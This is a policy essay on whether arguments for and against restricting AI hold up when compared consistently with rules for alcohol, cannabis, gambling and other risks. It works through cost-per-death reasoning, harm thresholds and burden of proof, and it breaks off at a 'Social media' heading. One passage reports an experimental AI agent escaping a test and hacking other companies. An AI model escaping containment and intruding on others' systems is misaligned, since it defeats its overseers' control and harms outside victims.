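# Testing arguments for AI restrictions against how other risks are treated

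## The argument that AI should be treated like other risks

Governments restrict many things that can hurt people, from alcohol and medicines to cars and restaurant kitchens, but some much more tightly than others. People often cite these differences when arguing over rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Some argue that lawmakers should leave AI alone because a product that does far more damage is still legal. Others argue that lawmakers should restrict AI because a product that does less damage faces tighter rules. Both arguments assume that similar risks deserve similar treatment.

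A consistency test checks whether the reason someone gives for restricting AI would, if applied evenly, also restrict other things that lawmakers leave alone. This turns the complaint that AI is treated unlike other risks into a question that evidence can help to answer. The test also applies to reasons for leaving AI alone, which may equally be reasons for lifting rules that hardly anyone wants to lift. The other source of risk in the comparison, such as alcohol or gambling, is called the comparator.

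### Who makes the argument

The best-known version of this argument in favor of restriction comes from Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and AI researcher who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. In the July 2026 Democracy Now! interview *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, he imagined opening a sandwich shop in New York. A health inspector finds 18 rats in the kitchen and forbids him to sell anything. Tegmark says he will instead release an AI girlfriend for 11-year-olds, an AI that can make bioweapons, and some robots he cannot control, and the inspector has to let him. He made a stronger claim to CNBC, quoted by MIT News, that AI is the only industry "that is completely unregulated right now".

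Others have used different comparisons. A June commentary in the Times Union, *We regulate taco carts more than artificial intelligence* (2025), compared AI with New York's street food vendors. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, compared it with washing machines and cartons of milk when he spoke to the BBC in October 2026, as Constantin reported in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK* (2026). In *The government regulates many harmful things*, a writer for The Martlet, a Canadian student newspaper, listed British Columbia's age limit of 19 for alcohol, cannabis and tobacco and its licences for drivers and gun owners, and asked why almost anyone may use generative AI.

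The researcher Katja Grace took up Tegmark's argument on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet. She wrote that AI occasionally encourages children to kill themselves and that most of the relevant scientists see a serious chance that it will destroy humanity, and she asked whether it should face at least the rules that paroxetine, an antidepressant, faces. Unlike most people who use the argument, she also examined the reasons given for leaving AI alone, such as that technology usually does more good than harm and that governments may regulate badly. She found that these reasons apply to nearly everything, including drug companies, so they cannot explain why AI in particular should be exempt. She guesses that AI escapes rules because it runs on computers, and regulating the motion of numbers feels unnatural. One reader objected that banking also happens largely online and is among the most heavily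 regulated parts of the economy, and suggested that AI escapes rules simply because it is new.

Tegmark's remark to CNBC is wrong if taken literally. PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (2026) reports that US state attorneys general already use consumer protection, privacy and professional licensing law against AI companies. Employment, cybersecurity and intellectual property law also apply, though the United States has no federal counterpart to the European Union's AI Act, according to Software Engineering Daily's *AI Regulation and What Every Tech Company Should Know* (2026). But it is true that a New York taco vendor needs a licence, a food safety course and an inspection before the first sale, while no general federal rule makes an AI company pass a comparable check before it releases a chatbot.

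In a May 2026 post, *Bad Criticism of LLMs (not AI)*, the Australian blogger Russell Coker argued that legislators should focus on more common causes of death before those linked to chatbots. Wikipedia's page of deaths linked to chatbots then had 16 entries, going back to 2023. Coker compared these with US figures on suicide among children, which showed a yearly rate of 2.3 per 100,000 in July, when schools are closed, and 3.9 on Mondays in January or November. He added that Australia alone recorded 308 homicide victims in 2003–2004 and that car accidents there kill more than three times as many people.

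These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The figure of sixteen covers only the cases that reached the press and then Wikipedia. The gap between July and January is a correlation with the school calendar, and nearly every child attends school, whereas chatbots had been widely available for only a few years. Coker's conclusion is milder than the one people often draw from figures like his. He wants effort in proportion to harm, and he supports legislation against AI-driven fraud. The stronger inference, that society must accept a risk because it already accepts a larger one, is what the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls the sheer size fallacy.

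Company heads also compare AI's risks with those of other products. In January 2026 Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, told people to keep their loved ones away from ChatGPT after a post linked it to nine deaths. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, answered that more than 50 people had apparently died in crashes related to Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. The Independent's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman clash over ChatGPT murder-suicide* (2026) reports both remarks. The Indian broadcaster NDTV, covering the same quarrel, cited a 2024 report of over two dozen Autopilot deaths in nearly 1,000 crashes. Altman said almost a billion people use ChatGPT but gave no matching figure for Autopilot, so readers could not work out which product is more dangerous to use. Even a sound comparison would not have settled whether ChatGPT is safe enough.

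A milder form of the argument compares AI with earlier technologies or scares. François Chollet, an AI researcher, wrote in November 2023 that AI as a technology doesn't need regulation any more than databases or transistors do, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. Arkoudas, in *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*, doubted that the features usually said to set AI apart justify stricter rules than ordinary faulty software faces. Omary and Huddleston (2026), in *What If AI Chatbots Are Saving Lives?*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, likened a bill to keep minors off companion chatbots (AI systems that act as a friend, partner or confidant) to past panics over comic books, rock music and video games.

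Both supporters and critics of AI restrictions use alcohol as a comparison. The Martlet article used the drinking age as a model for AI. Jeremy Straub, a computer scientist at North Dakota State University, used it as a warning. He granted that studies show benefits from a minimum age of 21, but cited one from Florida in which a change in the drinking age altered how and where people drank without lowering how much. The comparison therefore can't settle the argument until someone says which features of alcohol regulation are supposed to apply to AI.

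People who compare AI to other risks seldom say how the two are alike. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down the arguments that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast made about AI, and checked a sample of the results against human coders. Of 1,943 conclusions, 76 percent rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Speakers nearly always stated their facts but left out 42.5 percent of their value judgements. Podcast guests are an unusual sample, but the finding fits the sandwich shop comparison, which leaves the audience to assume that a chatbot and a kitchen are alike in the respect that matters.

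### Basic terms

A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as a wet floor or a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice. Risk adds how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. In its simplest form,

risk = probability × severity,

and where several outcomes are possible, one multiplies each probability by its severity and adds up the results. Suppose a product has a one in 100,000 chance each year of killing any given user, and a million people use it. The expected toll is 10 deaths a year. Now suppose a technology has a one in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 10,000 people. Its expected toll is also 10 a year, although in almost every year it kills nobody. The formula treats the two as equal. Whether lawmakers should is a separate matter, and much of the dispute about AI hangs on it.

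A product can harm its users, who chose it, or third parties, who did not. Economists call harm to third parties an externality when the buyer and seller can ignore it in agreeing on a price. For example, a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car had no say in the car's sale. Many people think the state has a weaker case for protecting adults from their own choices than for protecting other people from those choices. FIRE, a US free-speech organisation, objects to chatbot regulation, arguing that adulthood includes "the freedom to err". That argument gives little reason to oppose rules that protect children, and no reason to oppose rules that protect third parties.

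Comparisons of death counts usually leave out the benefits to users and everyone else. Omary and Huddleston cite a survey of more than 1,000 adolescents and young adults in which 13 percent had used a chatbot for mental health support, and over 90 percent of those had found it helpful. In another study, 30 of about 1,000 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, said without being asked that it had saved them from suicide. These reports are weak evidence that the chatbots prevented deaths, since nobody knows what the users would have done otherwise. For the same reason, Wikipedia's list is weak evidence that chatbots caused the deaths on it.

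### Three groups of AI harm

"AI" covers homework helpers, car software and systems that do not yet exist, and one comparator will rarely fit them all.

Everyday harm to users includes emotional dependence on a chatbot, encouragement of self-harm and bad advice about health, money or law. Alcohol and gambling are natural comparisons, because the user is usually the main victim and many users come to no harm. Exposure is growing fast. RAND's *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026) found that the share of young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice rose from about one in eight to about one in five in a year. Plaintiffs in a growing number of lawsuits blame chatbots for suicides.

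The second group of risks is harm to others, which includes fraud, discrimination and crashes. While Coker was writing his post, an AI system telephoned him with an investment scam. He also worries that police or banks will train software on their own biased records and so hide the bias in a mass of numbers. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) adds wrongful arrests and radicalisation. The Martlet's writer describes how users of X had its built-in AI tool, Grok, produce degrading pictures of real women. Consent is not part of the discussion here, because the victims never agreed to anything. Some products belong in both groups, as Autopilot does when a crash kills both the driver and someone in another car.

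The third group is possible catastrophes, in which an AI system helps terrorists make a biological weapon, disables critical infrastructure or escapes human control. Tegmark's case rests mainly on this group, although the AI girlfriend example belongs to the first. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an experimental agent, an AI system that acts on its own to reach a goal, had broken out of a test and hacked into several other companies. Tegmark said that the incident did no enormous harm and called it a "canary in the coal mine". The harm it did was that of an ordinary computer intrusion, and such intrusions can be counted and compared. The catastrophe Tegmark fears has never happened, so its probability has to be estimated from arguments and forecasts.

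Lawmakers sometimes put different kinds of harm under one heading. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act counts both a person's death and a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure as a "serious incident". A consistency test works better if it keeps these kinds of harm separate, partly because people disagree about them for different reasons. Koçak and colleagues found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagree mostly about forecasts and what causes what. Definitions and values played a much larger part in the debate about AI and human relationships. One guest accepted that a companion chatbot had reduced measured loneliness but disputed whether that kind of relief counts as the good in question.

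### The ladder of restrictions

"Regulate AI like milk" leaves open what anyone would have to do. Restrictions run from mild to severe, roughly in this order:

| Restriction | What it demands | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Information duty | The company tells users, victims or officials certain facts | Anyone may sell, buy and use the product |
| Age limit | The seller turns away people below a set age | Adults carry on, often after proving their age |
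| Design rule | The product must have, or must lack, certain features | Companies may sell whatever meets the rule |
| Liability | The company pays for harm that a court traces to its product | Companies decide how much care to take |
| Tax | Companies or buyers pay more | Anyone willing to pay may go ahead |
| Approval before release | A regulator examines the product and may refuse it | Companies may sell once the regulator agrees |
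| Ban | Nobody may sell the product, or use it in a given way | Other products and other uses |

The order is only rough, because a heavy tax can shrink a market more than a narrow ban does, and an age limit of 18 is a ban for a 15-year-old.

People have proposed AI restrictions at every level of strictness. Smith's interview alone covers three: a duty to tell victims when a rogue AI agent breaks into their systems, an "emergency brake" on AI that controls critical infrastructure, and government sign-off before the most advanced models are released. He used milk as the comparison for all three, so the comparison by itself does little to show which restriction is appropriate. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI* (2026) mentions a suspicion that some executives who want AI development to slow down hope for rules that protect their companies' lead.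 That suspicion is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but it does not refute them.

Among the milder measures, ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) supports disclosure of paid content and better parental controls, but opposes age checks for all users, time limits and reliance on warning labels. The GUARD Act, which Omary and Huddleston criticise, would make every American prove their age before using a chatbot and bar under-18s from companion chatbots. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* opposes both a legal duty to build in a suicide protocol and liability for conversations that someone later links to harm. It predicts that nervous companies will cut off distressed users or bombard them with crisis-line numbers.

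Taxes have had fewer advocates. In 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari called for a tax on major AI investments to pay for oversight (Fortune, 2023). Unlike a beer tax, it would fall on investors and would not directly discourage use. Among the stricter proposals, Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) proposes requiring approval for AI companions before sale, with recalls for the many already on the market. Sharma would license the engineers who build commercial AI instead of approving each product. Tegmark wants an outright ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement.

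### The steps of the test

1. Write out the complaint in full: the harm, the restriction that someone proposes or opposes, and the reason, including any premise the speaker left unsaid.
2. Decide what it would mean to hold AI and the comparator to the same standard.
3. Find out which rules the comparator really faces, and how well they work.
4. Measure both harms on one scale, counting only attributable harm, the part that would not have happened without the product.
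5. Count what the restriction itself would cost, including lost benefits and any countervailing risk, meaning a danger that the restriction creates or increases.
6. Where nobody can yet measure the harm, as with catastrophe, decide how much evidence a regulator needs before acting and who has to supply it.
7. Look for a real difference between AI and the comparator, a feature that would justify different treatment wherever it occurred, and ask whether bias explains whatever gap is left.
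8. If part of the gap has no justification, choose whether to change the rules for AI, for the comparator or for both.

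## What "the same standard" can mean

The test starts with writing out the complaint in full. Suppose an advocate wants a regulator to approve every companion chatbot before release, because some users become dependent on them. A critic replies that alcohol also causes dependence, yet no brewer has to prove that a new beer won't. If R stands for the restriction and H for the harm, the critic's argument runs:

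1. AI should bear restriction R because it causes harm H.
2. So anything that causes H should bear R.
3. Alcohol causes H.
4. Alcohol does not bear R, and the advocate doesn't want it to.

Lines 2 and 3 imply that alcohol should bear R, which conflicts with line 4. The advocate has to give something up and can do so in four ways.

The advocate can drop the rule and admit that dependence alone is no reason to require approval. This removes one reason for R but leaves open whether a better one exists. Or the advocate can accept that brewers should need approval too. Few people who want AI rules would accept this, and those who wouldn't probably never believed dependence alone was enough.

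More often, the advocate will name a real difference. Line 2 then becomes "anything that causes H and has feature F should bear R". For instance, the alcohol in beer stays the same, but a company can change a chatbot overnight, so last year's experience is a poor guide to this year's product. That is a fair answer only if the advocate would also count this against online slot machines, which their operators can change just as quickly.

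The advocate can also claim a practical exception, arguing that R should apply to alcohol in principle but that enforcement would fail because people can brew at home. Exceptions must also be applied consistently. This one may cover part of AI, since people can download some models and run them on their own machines.

This form of the test also applies to arguments against restriction. Someone who opposes age limits on chatbots because parents should decide has to say whether parents should also decide when their children can buy beer.

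### Why a larger risk proves little

Many people skip these premises and only compare sizes: alcohol kills far more people than chatbots do, so lawmakers should leave chatbots alone. Hansson (2004), in *Fallacies of risk*, listed ten errors of reasoning that are common in public debates about risk, and the sheer size fallacy comes first. In outline:

- Society accepts X.
- Y is a smaller risk than X.
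- So society should accept Y.

The climate scientist Judith Curry reprinted Hansson's explanation in a blog post also titled *Fallacies of risk*. In his example, someone is told they must accept exposure to a chemical because lightning is more likely to kill them, but nobody chooses between the chemical and lightning. A comparison can guide a decision directly only if the two things are alternatives in that decision, so someone judging a pesticide should compare it with other pesticides or other ways of controlling pests. Hansson adds that people rarely accept a risk by itself, but rather as part of a package that includes its benefits and whatever else comes with it.

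The alternatives to a companion chatbot include the same chatbot with an age limit, a chatbot with a safer design, and no chatbot at all. Beer is an alternative only if lonely people would drink more without the chatbot, or if regulators must divide the same inspectors and budget between the two.

The converse sheer size fallacy is the reverse argument that society should reject Y because it rejects X and Y is a larger risk. Tegmark's sandwich shop example comes close to this if one takes it to mean that, because an inspector closes a kitchen over 18 rats, someone must stop a technology that could do more damage.

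An invented example shows why both arguments fail. Suppose commuting by car kills 1,000 people a year in some country. Millions of people need to get to work, and the only remaining measure that would save many lives is a much lower speed limit. It would prevent 100 deaths a year and cost $10 billion in lost time, or $100 million per death prevented. Suppose also that one brand of heater kills 10 people a year by tipping over. The maker sells 500,000 heaters a year and could fit each with a $2 cut-off switch. This would prevent nine of the 10 deaths for $1 million a year, or about $110,000 per death prevented.

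A government can reasonably accept road deaths and still make the heater's maker fit the switch. Under the sheer size argument, the maker wouldn't have to, because 10 deaths are fewer than 1,000, and nine people a year would die for lack of a $2 part. Under the converse argument, the government would have to close the roads because it won't tolerate the heater deaths. Both arguments leave out what each measure would prevent and what it would cost.

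Risks also add up. If 10 deaths from heaters are acceptable because commuting kills 1,000, then 10 deaths from any other product are acceptable too. A hundred such products would kill as many people as commuting does, and the argument would still give no reason to reject the next one.

Something similar can happen with advanced AI. Many developers judge a new model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). A related rule in European transport regulation, known by its French initials GAMAB, allows a new system to introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. Such a rule can hold risk steady if the baseline is fixed. But if a developer compares each model with those already on sale and allows a small increase every time, the baseline rises with each release.

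Comparing sizes can still give people an idea of how big an unfamiliar risk is. In *Is This a Good Risk Comparison?*, a checklist for people who explain risks to the public, Sandman (1993) asked whether the speaker really wants to make the size clear or to "show up" opponents. He also asked whether the comparison seems to preempt the decision about what is acceptable, which he did not regard as a technical question.

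### Four meanings

People who complain of a double standard may have any of four things in mind.

The simplest meaning is **the same rule**, such as an age limit of 18 for both products or an inspection before the first sale. Anyone can check this by reading the law, but the same rule can affect two products very differently. A shop assistant can look at a customer's driving licence without keeping a copy, while a chatbot company may have to collect identity documents from every adult who uses its service.

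Others mean **the same harm threshold**, a level of harm above which a regulator steps in. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, surveyed how other industries use such limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Because the two limits use different units, we would have to convert them to tell which industry is stricter. For advanced AI, companies mostly set limits on what a model can do, because estimates of the risk are still very unreliable.

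A threshold also leaves out who runs the risk and who gains from it. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* gives the case of a person who creates a danger to earn a fortune. The risk may be the same size whether that person or somebody else is in danger, but most people would not find the two cases equally acceptable.

Economists usually take "the same standard" to mean **the same marginal cost of harm averted**. On this view, what society gives up to prevent one more death, including money, time and lost benefits, should be the same for every risk. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff, in *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety*, explains the calculation British workplace regulators use. If a machine kills one in 10,000 operators a year, a factory with 1,000 operators should expect 0.1 deaths a year. A modification that halves the danger saves 0.05 lives a year, or half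 a life over 10 years. At £1 million for each death prevented, roughly the official British figure when he wrote, the factory must make the modification if it costs less than £500,000.

If every regulator used the same figure, no one could save more lives by moving money from one danger to another. To see why, let D₁(x₁) be the number of deaths from one source when society spends x₁ on preventing them, and D₂(x₂) the same for another source. With a fixed total budget, D₁ + D₂ is smallest when

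−D₁′(x₁) = −D₂′(x₂),

that is, when one more dollar prevents the same number of deaths in either place. Suppose the last million dollars spent on source 1 prevented 0.1 deaths and another million spent on source 2 would prevent one. Moving a million from source 1 to source 2 then saves 0.9 lives. As society uses up the cheap remedies for source 2, each further death there costs more to prevent, and eventually the gap closes. If even the cheapest remedy for a source costs too much, the source gets no money, however many people it kills. The total number of deaths doesn't appear in the condition at all, so the rule gives no support to the sheer size argument or its converse.

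Finally, the same standard can mean **the same burden of proof**, where a government needs the same amount of evidence before it acts and the same party has to produce it. Drug companies must show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, whereas officials who want stricter alcohol rules usually have to show that the rules are needed. It makes sense to require more proof for harsher rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that regulations preventing companies from deploying certain models in certain ways call for careful cost-benefit analysis, but that requiring companies to register large models with the government often has little downside. For more than a century, engineers have adjusted levels of proof to the safety they need, according to Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004). Much of the dispute over the precautionary principle, a family of rules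 for acting against possible harm before anyone has proved it, is about this burden.

### One case, four verdicts

Imagine a country whose government is considering whether to bar under-18s from companion chatbots. All the figures are invented.

| | Alcohol | Companion chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 20 million | 2 million |
| Attributable deaths a year | 10,000 | 20, by officials' best guess |
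| Yearly risk of death per user | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Rule for under-18s | No sales | None |
| Highest cost per death averted that the country has accepted | $3 million | Not yet set |
| Evidence | Long studies comparing regions with different rules | Reports of single cases |

If the standard is the same rule, the government should impose the ban, because under-18s can't buy alcohol either.

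Under the same harm threshold, the country should do nothing about the chatbots. It restricts products that kill more than one in 10,000 of their users each year, and the chatbots' death rate is a tenth of that. But if the threshold were 10 deaths a year in total, the chatbots would exceed it, so the conclusion can depend on whether the threshold is a rate or a total.

Under the equal-marginal-cost rule, the government should reject the ban and instead require chatbots to pass anyone who talks about suicide to a human counselor. The ban would cost $40 million a year, counting both the age checks and what teenagers would lose, and would prevent five deaths. That is $8 million per death prevented, much more than the country pays to prevent deaths from alcohol. The counselor rule would cost $6 million and prevent three deaths, at $2 million each. Choosing the ban instead would prevent two more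 deaths for another $34 million, or $17 million each, which is more than twice the ban's average cost.

All these calculations assume that the officials' guess of 20 deaths is right. Holding chatbots to the same burden of proof as alcohol rules out that assumption. The country set its drinking age after researchers had compared regions with different rules, and nobody has done anything like that for chatbots. Neither the ban nor the counselor rule could go ahead yet, but a requirement that companies report serious incidents might, because it costs little and would produce some of the missing evidence.

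Which meaning to use depends on the reason in line 1. If the advocate's reason is that children can't judge the danger for themselves, it is natural to demand the same rule for both products. If it is to save as many lives as possible, the cost per death prevented matters. An argument fails if the speaker changes meaning halfway, which is easy to do. For example, "alcohol kills more people, so chatbots should have no age limit" moves from a claim about thresholds to one about rules, and alcohol has an age limit.

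### The case for consistency

The moral case for a single standard is that a death a chatbot contributed to is no better or worse for the victim than a death from drink, so it hardly matters which department is in charge. Donald Franklin builds a method of cost-benefit analysis on the claim that everyone's future years of life have equal intrinsic value to society at the moment of decision. He concludes that governments should value a reduction in risk equally for all persons. Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, groups policies on alcohol, recreational drugs, firearms, cars and consumer products as policies that reduce the risk of premature death, and sets out to judge them all by their effects on people's well-being.

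Consistency can also save lives. Hansson gives the example of a region that expects 400 traffic deaths a year if seat belts are optional and 300 if they are compulsory. With so many accidents, chance variation averages out, so a government that chooses the option with fewer expected deaths will save about 100 lives a year. He thinks there is a case for applying the same criterion to all car safety equipment.

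British rail safety spending shows how treating risks unevenly can save fewer lives for the same money. In the decade before Wolff wrote, about six passengers a year died in rail accidents, while around 3,500 people a year died on the roads. Britain had recently spent about £585 million on equipment to prevent collisions after a train passes a red light, at between £5 million and £20 million per life saved. There were signs that the money could have saved perhaps 10 times as many lives on the roads. Wolff uses the term "irrationality argument" for the inference that such spending is irrational.

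The argument from averages holds only when luck can even out over many decisions. Hansson compares a 0.001 chance of an event that kills 50 people with a 0.1 chance of one that kills a single person. The expected deaths are 0.05 and 0.1, but nobody can know which choice will lead to fewer deaths in a single decision. A nuclear war would be too large for any number of other decisions to even out. The case for equal marginal cost is therefore much stronger for everyday chatbot harm than for the catastrophes Tegmark fears.

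Consistency also guards against special pleading. A company that has spent a lot of money on a model has a strong incentive to judge its risk tolerable once the results are in. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a threshold in advance helps prevent this motivated reasoning. They also warn that thresholds may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates, so a fixed standard still depends on the people who estimate the risk.

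### The "technocratic dream"

Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, rejects the idea of one standard for every sector, calling it the "technocratic dream". Under this idea, analysts would calculate the risks of breast cancer screening, railways, workplaces and chemicals by a uniform method, then divide the money so as to minimize the total risk. Hansson objects that risk in each sector is tied up with other issues. Traffic safety depends on town planning, for example, and workplace safety on labor law. In his view, a single calculation is insensitive to these concerns and incompatible with democracy as we know it. The risks of alcohol and AI are also tied up with other issues, since a rule about beer affects pubs, farming and tax revenue, and a rule about chatbots affects schools, health care and speech.

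Hansson also objects that adding up total risks and benefits ignores who bears the risks and who gets the benefits. His example is a polluting factory whose benefits to Sweden as a whole outweigh the harm to health, although the neighbors bear all the harm and get only a small share of the benefits. Hermansson (2005) similarly criticizes the demand for consistent risk management. In its usual form, which she calls the Standard Model, a risk is acceptable if total benefits exceed total costs, and this can't protect an individual from unfair exposure. She sets out two alternatives, one based on inviolable rights and the other on fair procedure.

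Wolff also doubts the irrationality argument because it assumes that safety policy exists only to reduce objective risk. If policy also aims to make people feel safe, expensive railway equipment may help do that. Defenders would reply that governments should correct false fears with good information, but Wolff thinks this is expensive and seldom works well.

These objections are reasons not to let one calculation settle every decision, but we can still ask people to explain why they treat two risks differently. Whatever connects alcohol to the rest of life can go into the argument as feature F, and anyone can then check whether other cases share it. If pubs deserve leniency because they bring lonely people together, companion chatbots may deserve some too, insofar as they relieve loneliness. If people who live near factories deserve protection because others impose the risk on them, so do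 the victims of AI fraud.

Hansson's alternative is a uniform standard of this kind. He proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to harm by others, though the right can give way in exceptional cases. Anyone who wants to impose a risk on "Ms Smith" has to justify exposing her in particular. He doesn't limit this right to one sector, and it's hard to see how he could.

Comparing sectors does not take the decision away from voters either. Koessler and colleagues want thresholds to inform decisions about AI without determining them, and point out that regulators can consult the public when setting thresholds. When Wolff wrote, British officials were discussing a further railway safety system that would cost close to £100 million for each passenger's life saved. A parliament that knows this figure can still choose to buy the system.

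A harder problem is that the test's answer may depend on how people group the decisions. Hansson notes that protecting workers against radiation may get a different priority depending on whether officials group it with other radiation issues or with other workplace issues. Lawmakers could likewise group companion chatbots with toys, medical devices, gambling or books, so someone who uses only one comparator can get almost any answer by choosing which one. The remedy is to test the argument with several comparators, including at least one that the speaker would rather avoid.

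## The rules for alcohol, cannabis, gambling and social media

Alcohol, cannabis, gambling and social media often come up in arguments about AI because most people who use them enjoy them and some become addicted. Lawmakers wrote the rules for each separately, with a different danger in mind. The drinking age was meant to reduce road deaths, cannabis laws to reduce drug abuse, gambling laws to prevent crime and cheating, and recent social media laws to protect children's mental health.

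### Alcohol

In the United States, nobody under 21 may buy alcohol. This is state law, but the National Minimum Drinking Age Act of 1984 withholds some federal highway money from any state that sets a lower age, and every state has complied. Congress acted because teenagers were driving to neighboring states with lower drinking ages and crashing on the way home. Germany lets people buy beer and wine at 16, and most of Europe has settled on 18. Even the American rule has exceptions. Texas, for example, lets a minor drink in front of a parent.

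A bureau of the US Treasury regulates alcohol producers and wholesalers, and bars and shops need a state licence. In 17 states the government sells spirits, either to retailers or in its own shops. At the full federal rates, a shot of whiskey carries about 13 cents of tax, a can of beer about five and a glass of wine about four, although all three contain roughly the same amount of alcohol.

Federal officials must approve the label on a bottle of alcohol before the bottle crosses state lines. They check the wording, the stated alcohol content and the health warning that Congress wrote in 1988, which covers pregnancy, driving and health problems. They don't assess whether the drink will make people ill or dependent. Food law does forbid unsafe additives, and in November 2010 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told four companies that the caffeine in their alcoholic drinks was one. The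 best known of these drinks, Four Loko, returned to the market without caffeine.

American brewers may advertise on television under the industry's own code, whereas France bans alcohol advertising on television. In most states, a bar may be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who then runs someone over. Distillers are much less likely to be held liable. An influential 1965 summary of American product law states that good whiskey isn't unreasonably dangerous merely because it makes some people drunk, and courts have mostly agreed.

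### Cannabis

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, covers drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, and it forbids nearly everything except approved research. The attorney general normally has to weigh eight factors about a drug's effects and its risk to public health before choosing a schedule. Congress itself put marijuana in Schedule I, without this review (Congressional Research Service, *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana*, 2026). Alcohol is not subject to the review because the Act's definition of a controlled substance excludes spirits, wine, beer and tobacco.

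By March 2026, 40 states had comprehensive medical marijuana laws and 24 had legalized recreational use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Status of Marijuana and the Policy Gap with States* (2026). The recreational laws set a minimum age of 21, and nearly all these states license the shops. They generally require a laboratory to test each batch for strength and contaminants, which no state requires for beer. Some add heavy taxes, such as Washington State's 37 percent. Marijuana remains illegal under federal law, though recent administrations have seldom prosecuted people who follow their state's rules.

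On April 23, 2026, the Justice Department moved some marijuana to Schedule III, which covers drugs with an accepted medical use. The order applies to marijuana sold under a state medical licence and to any marijuana product that the FDA approves. Recreational marijuana remains in Schedule I. The department said the order recognized the states' long experience of regulating medical marijuana and would help research. The head of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) promised "consistency and oversight" in an area that had lacked both. But the department issued the order under its power to carry out drug treaties, which doesn't require the usual findings about a drug's risks.

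Whether all marijuana should move to Schedule III is a separate matter. The DEA held hearings on this over the summer and, according to NORML's *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026), limited them to participants who oppose the move. NORML campaigns for legalization, so it has an interest in how people see the hearings. *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (Angell, 2026) reported that the two sides had filed their last briefs in early November and were waiting for the judge's decision. Even moving all marijuana to Schedule III would leave recreational sales illegal under federal law.

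The schedule also affects taxes. A business that illegally sells a Schedule I or II drug can't deduct ordinary expenses from its taxable income. Suppose a recreational marijuana shop and a liquor store each have $1 million left after paying for their stock, then spend $900,000 on rent and wages, leaving a profit of $100,000. At the 21 percent corporate rate, the liquor store owes $21,000, while the marijuana shop owes $210,000, more than twice its profit.

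Hemp is cannabis with very little of the intoxicating compound THC. A loophole in its legal definition let companies sell intoxicating hemp drinks and gummies in ordinary shops until Congress closed it in late 2025. NORML's *Federal Ban on Non-Organic Hemp Cannabinoids Takes Effect* (2026) reports that the ban on synthetic versions began on November 12, 2026, and that a ban on any hemp product with more than 0.4 milligrams of THC per container follows on December 11. Angell's *Hemp Farmers Plead With Congress To Delay THC Product Ban* (2026) reports that farmers from 13 states have asked Congress to regulate these products instead of banning them.

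To sell cannabis as a medicine through the usual approval process, a seller has to prove to the FDA that it is safe and effective, and nobody has yet done this for marijuana itself. State-licensed sellers don't need that proof, but they have to show that they follow the state's rules, and the buyer needs a doctor's certificate.

### Gambling

Until 2018, a 1992 federal law stopped nearly every state except Nevada from legalizing ordinary sports betting. The Supreme Court struck it down in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* because Congress can't order state legislatures to keep a ban. The justices didn't weigh the harms of betting, and Congress remained free to regulate sports betting directly. By the end of 2025, 39 states and the District of Columbia had legalized sports betting, most of them on phones as well as in person. The minimum age for sports betting is 21 in most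 of these states and 18 in a few, while most states sell lottery tickets at 18.

Gambling companies have to prove more than brewers do before they open, but they have to prove different things. An applicant for a Nevada casino licence must prove good character and sound finances. Regulators approve each model of slot machine and require it to pay back at least 75 percent of what people stake over time. Nevada's declared aim is for the public to trust that the games are honest and free of crime. A fair machine can therefore be legal even if players find it extremely hard to stop.

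British gambling law also aims to protect children and vulnerable people. Since 2025, Britain has limited stakes on online slots to £5 a spin, or £2 for people under 25. Italy bans nearly all gambling advertising. Most American states require bookmakers to print a helpline number and forbid them to target minors. State taxes on bookmakers' takings range from 6.75 percent in Nevada to 51 percent in New York.

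American courts have usually refused to hold casinos liable for a customer's addiction. In 2008 a federal judge in New Jersey dismissed a claim by Arelia Taveras, a lawyer who had lost nearly a million dollars and said that casinos let her keep gambling for days.

What counts as gambling is also changing. In 2025 Kalshi, a federally licensed commodities exchange, began selling contracts on the results of sports games to people aged 18 and over across the country. To a customer, these contracts are very hard to tell apart from bets. Several states say they are unlicensed betting and have fought them in court.

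### Social media

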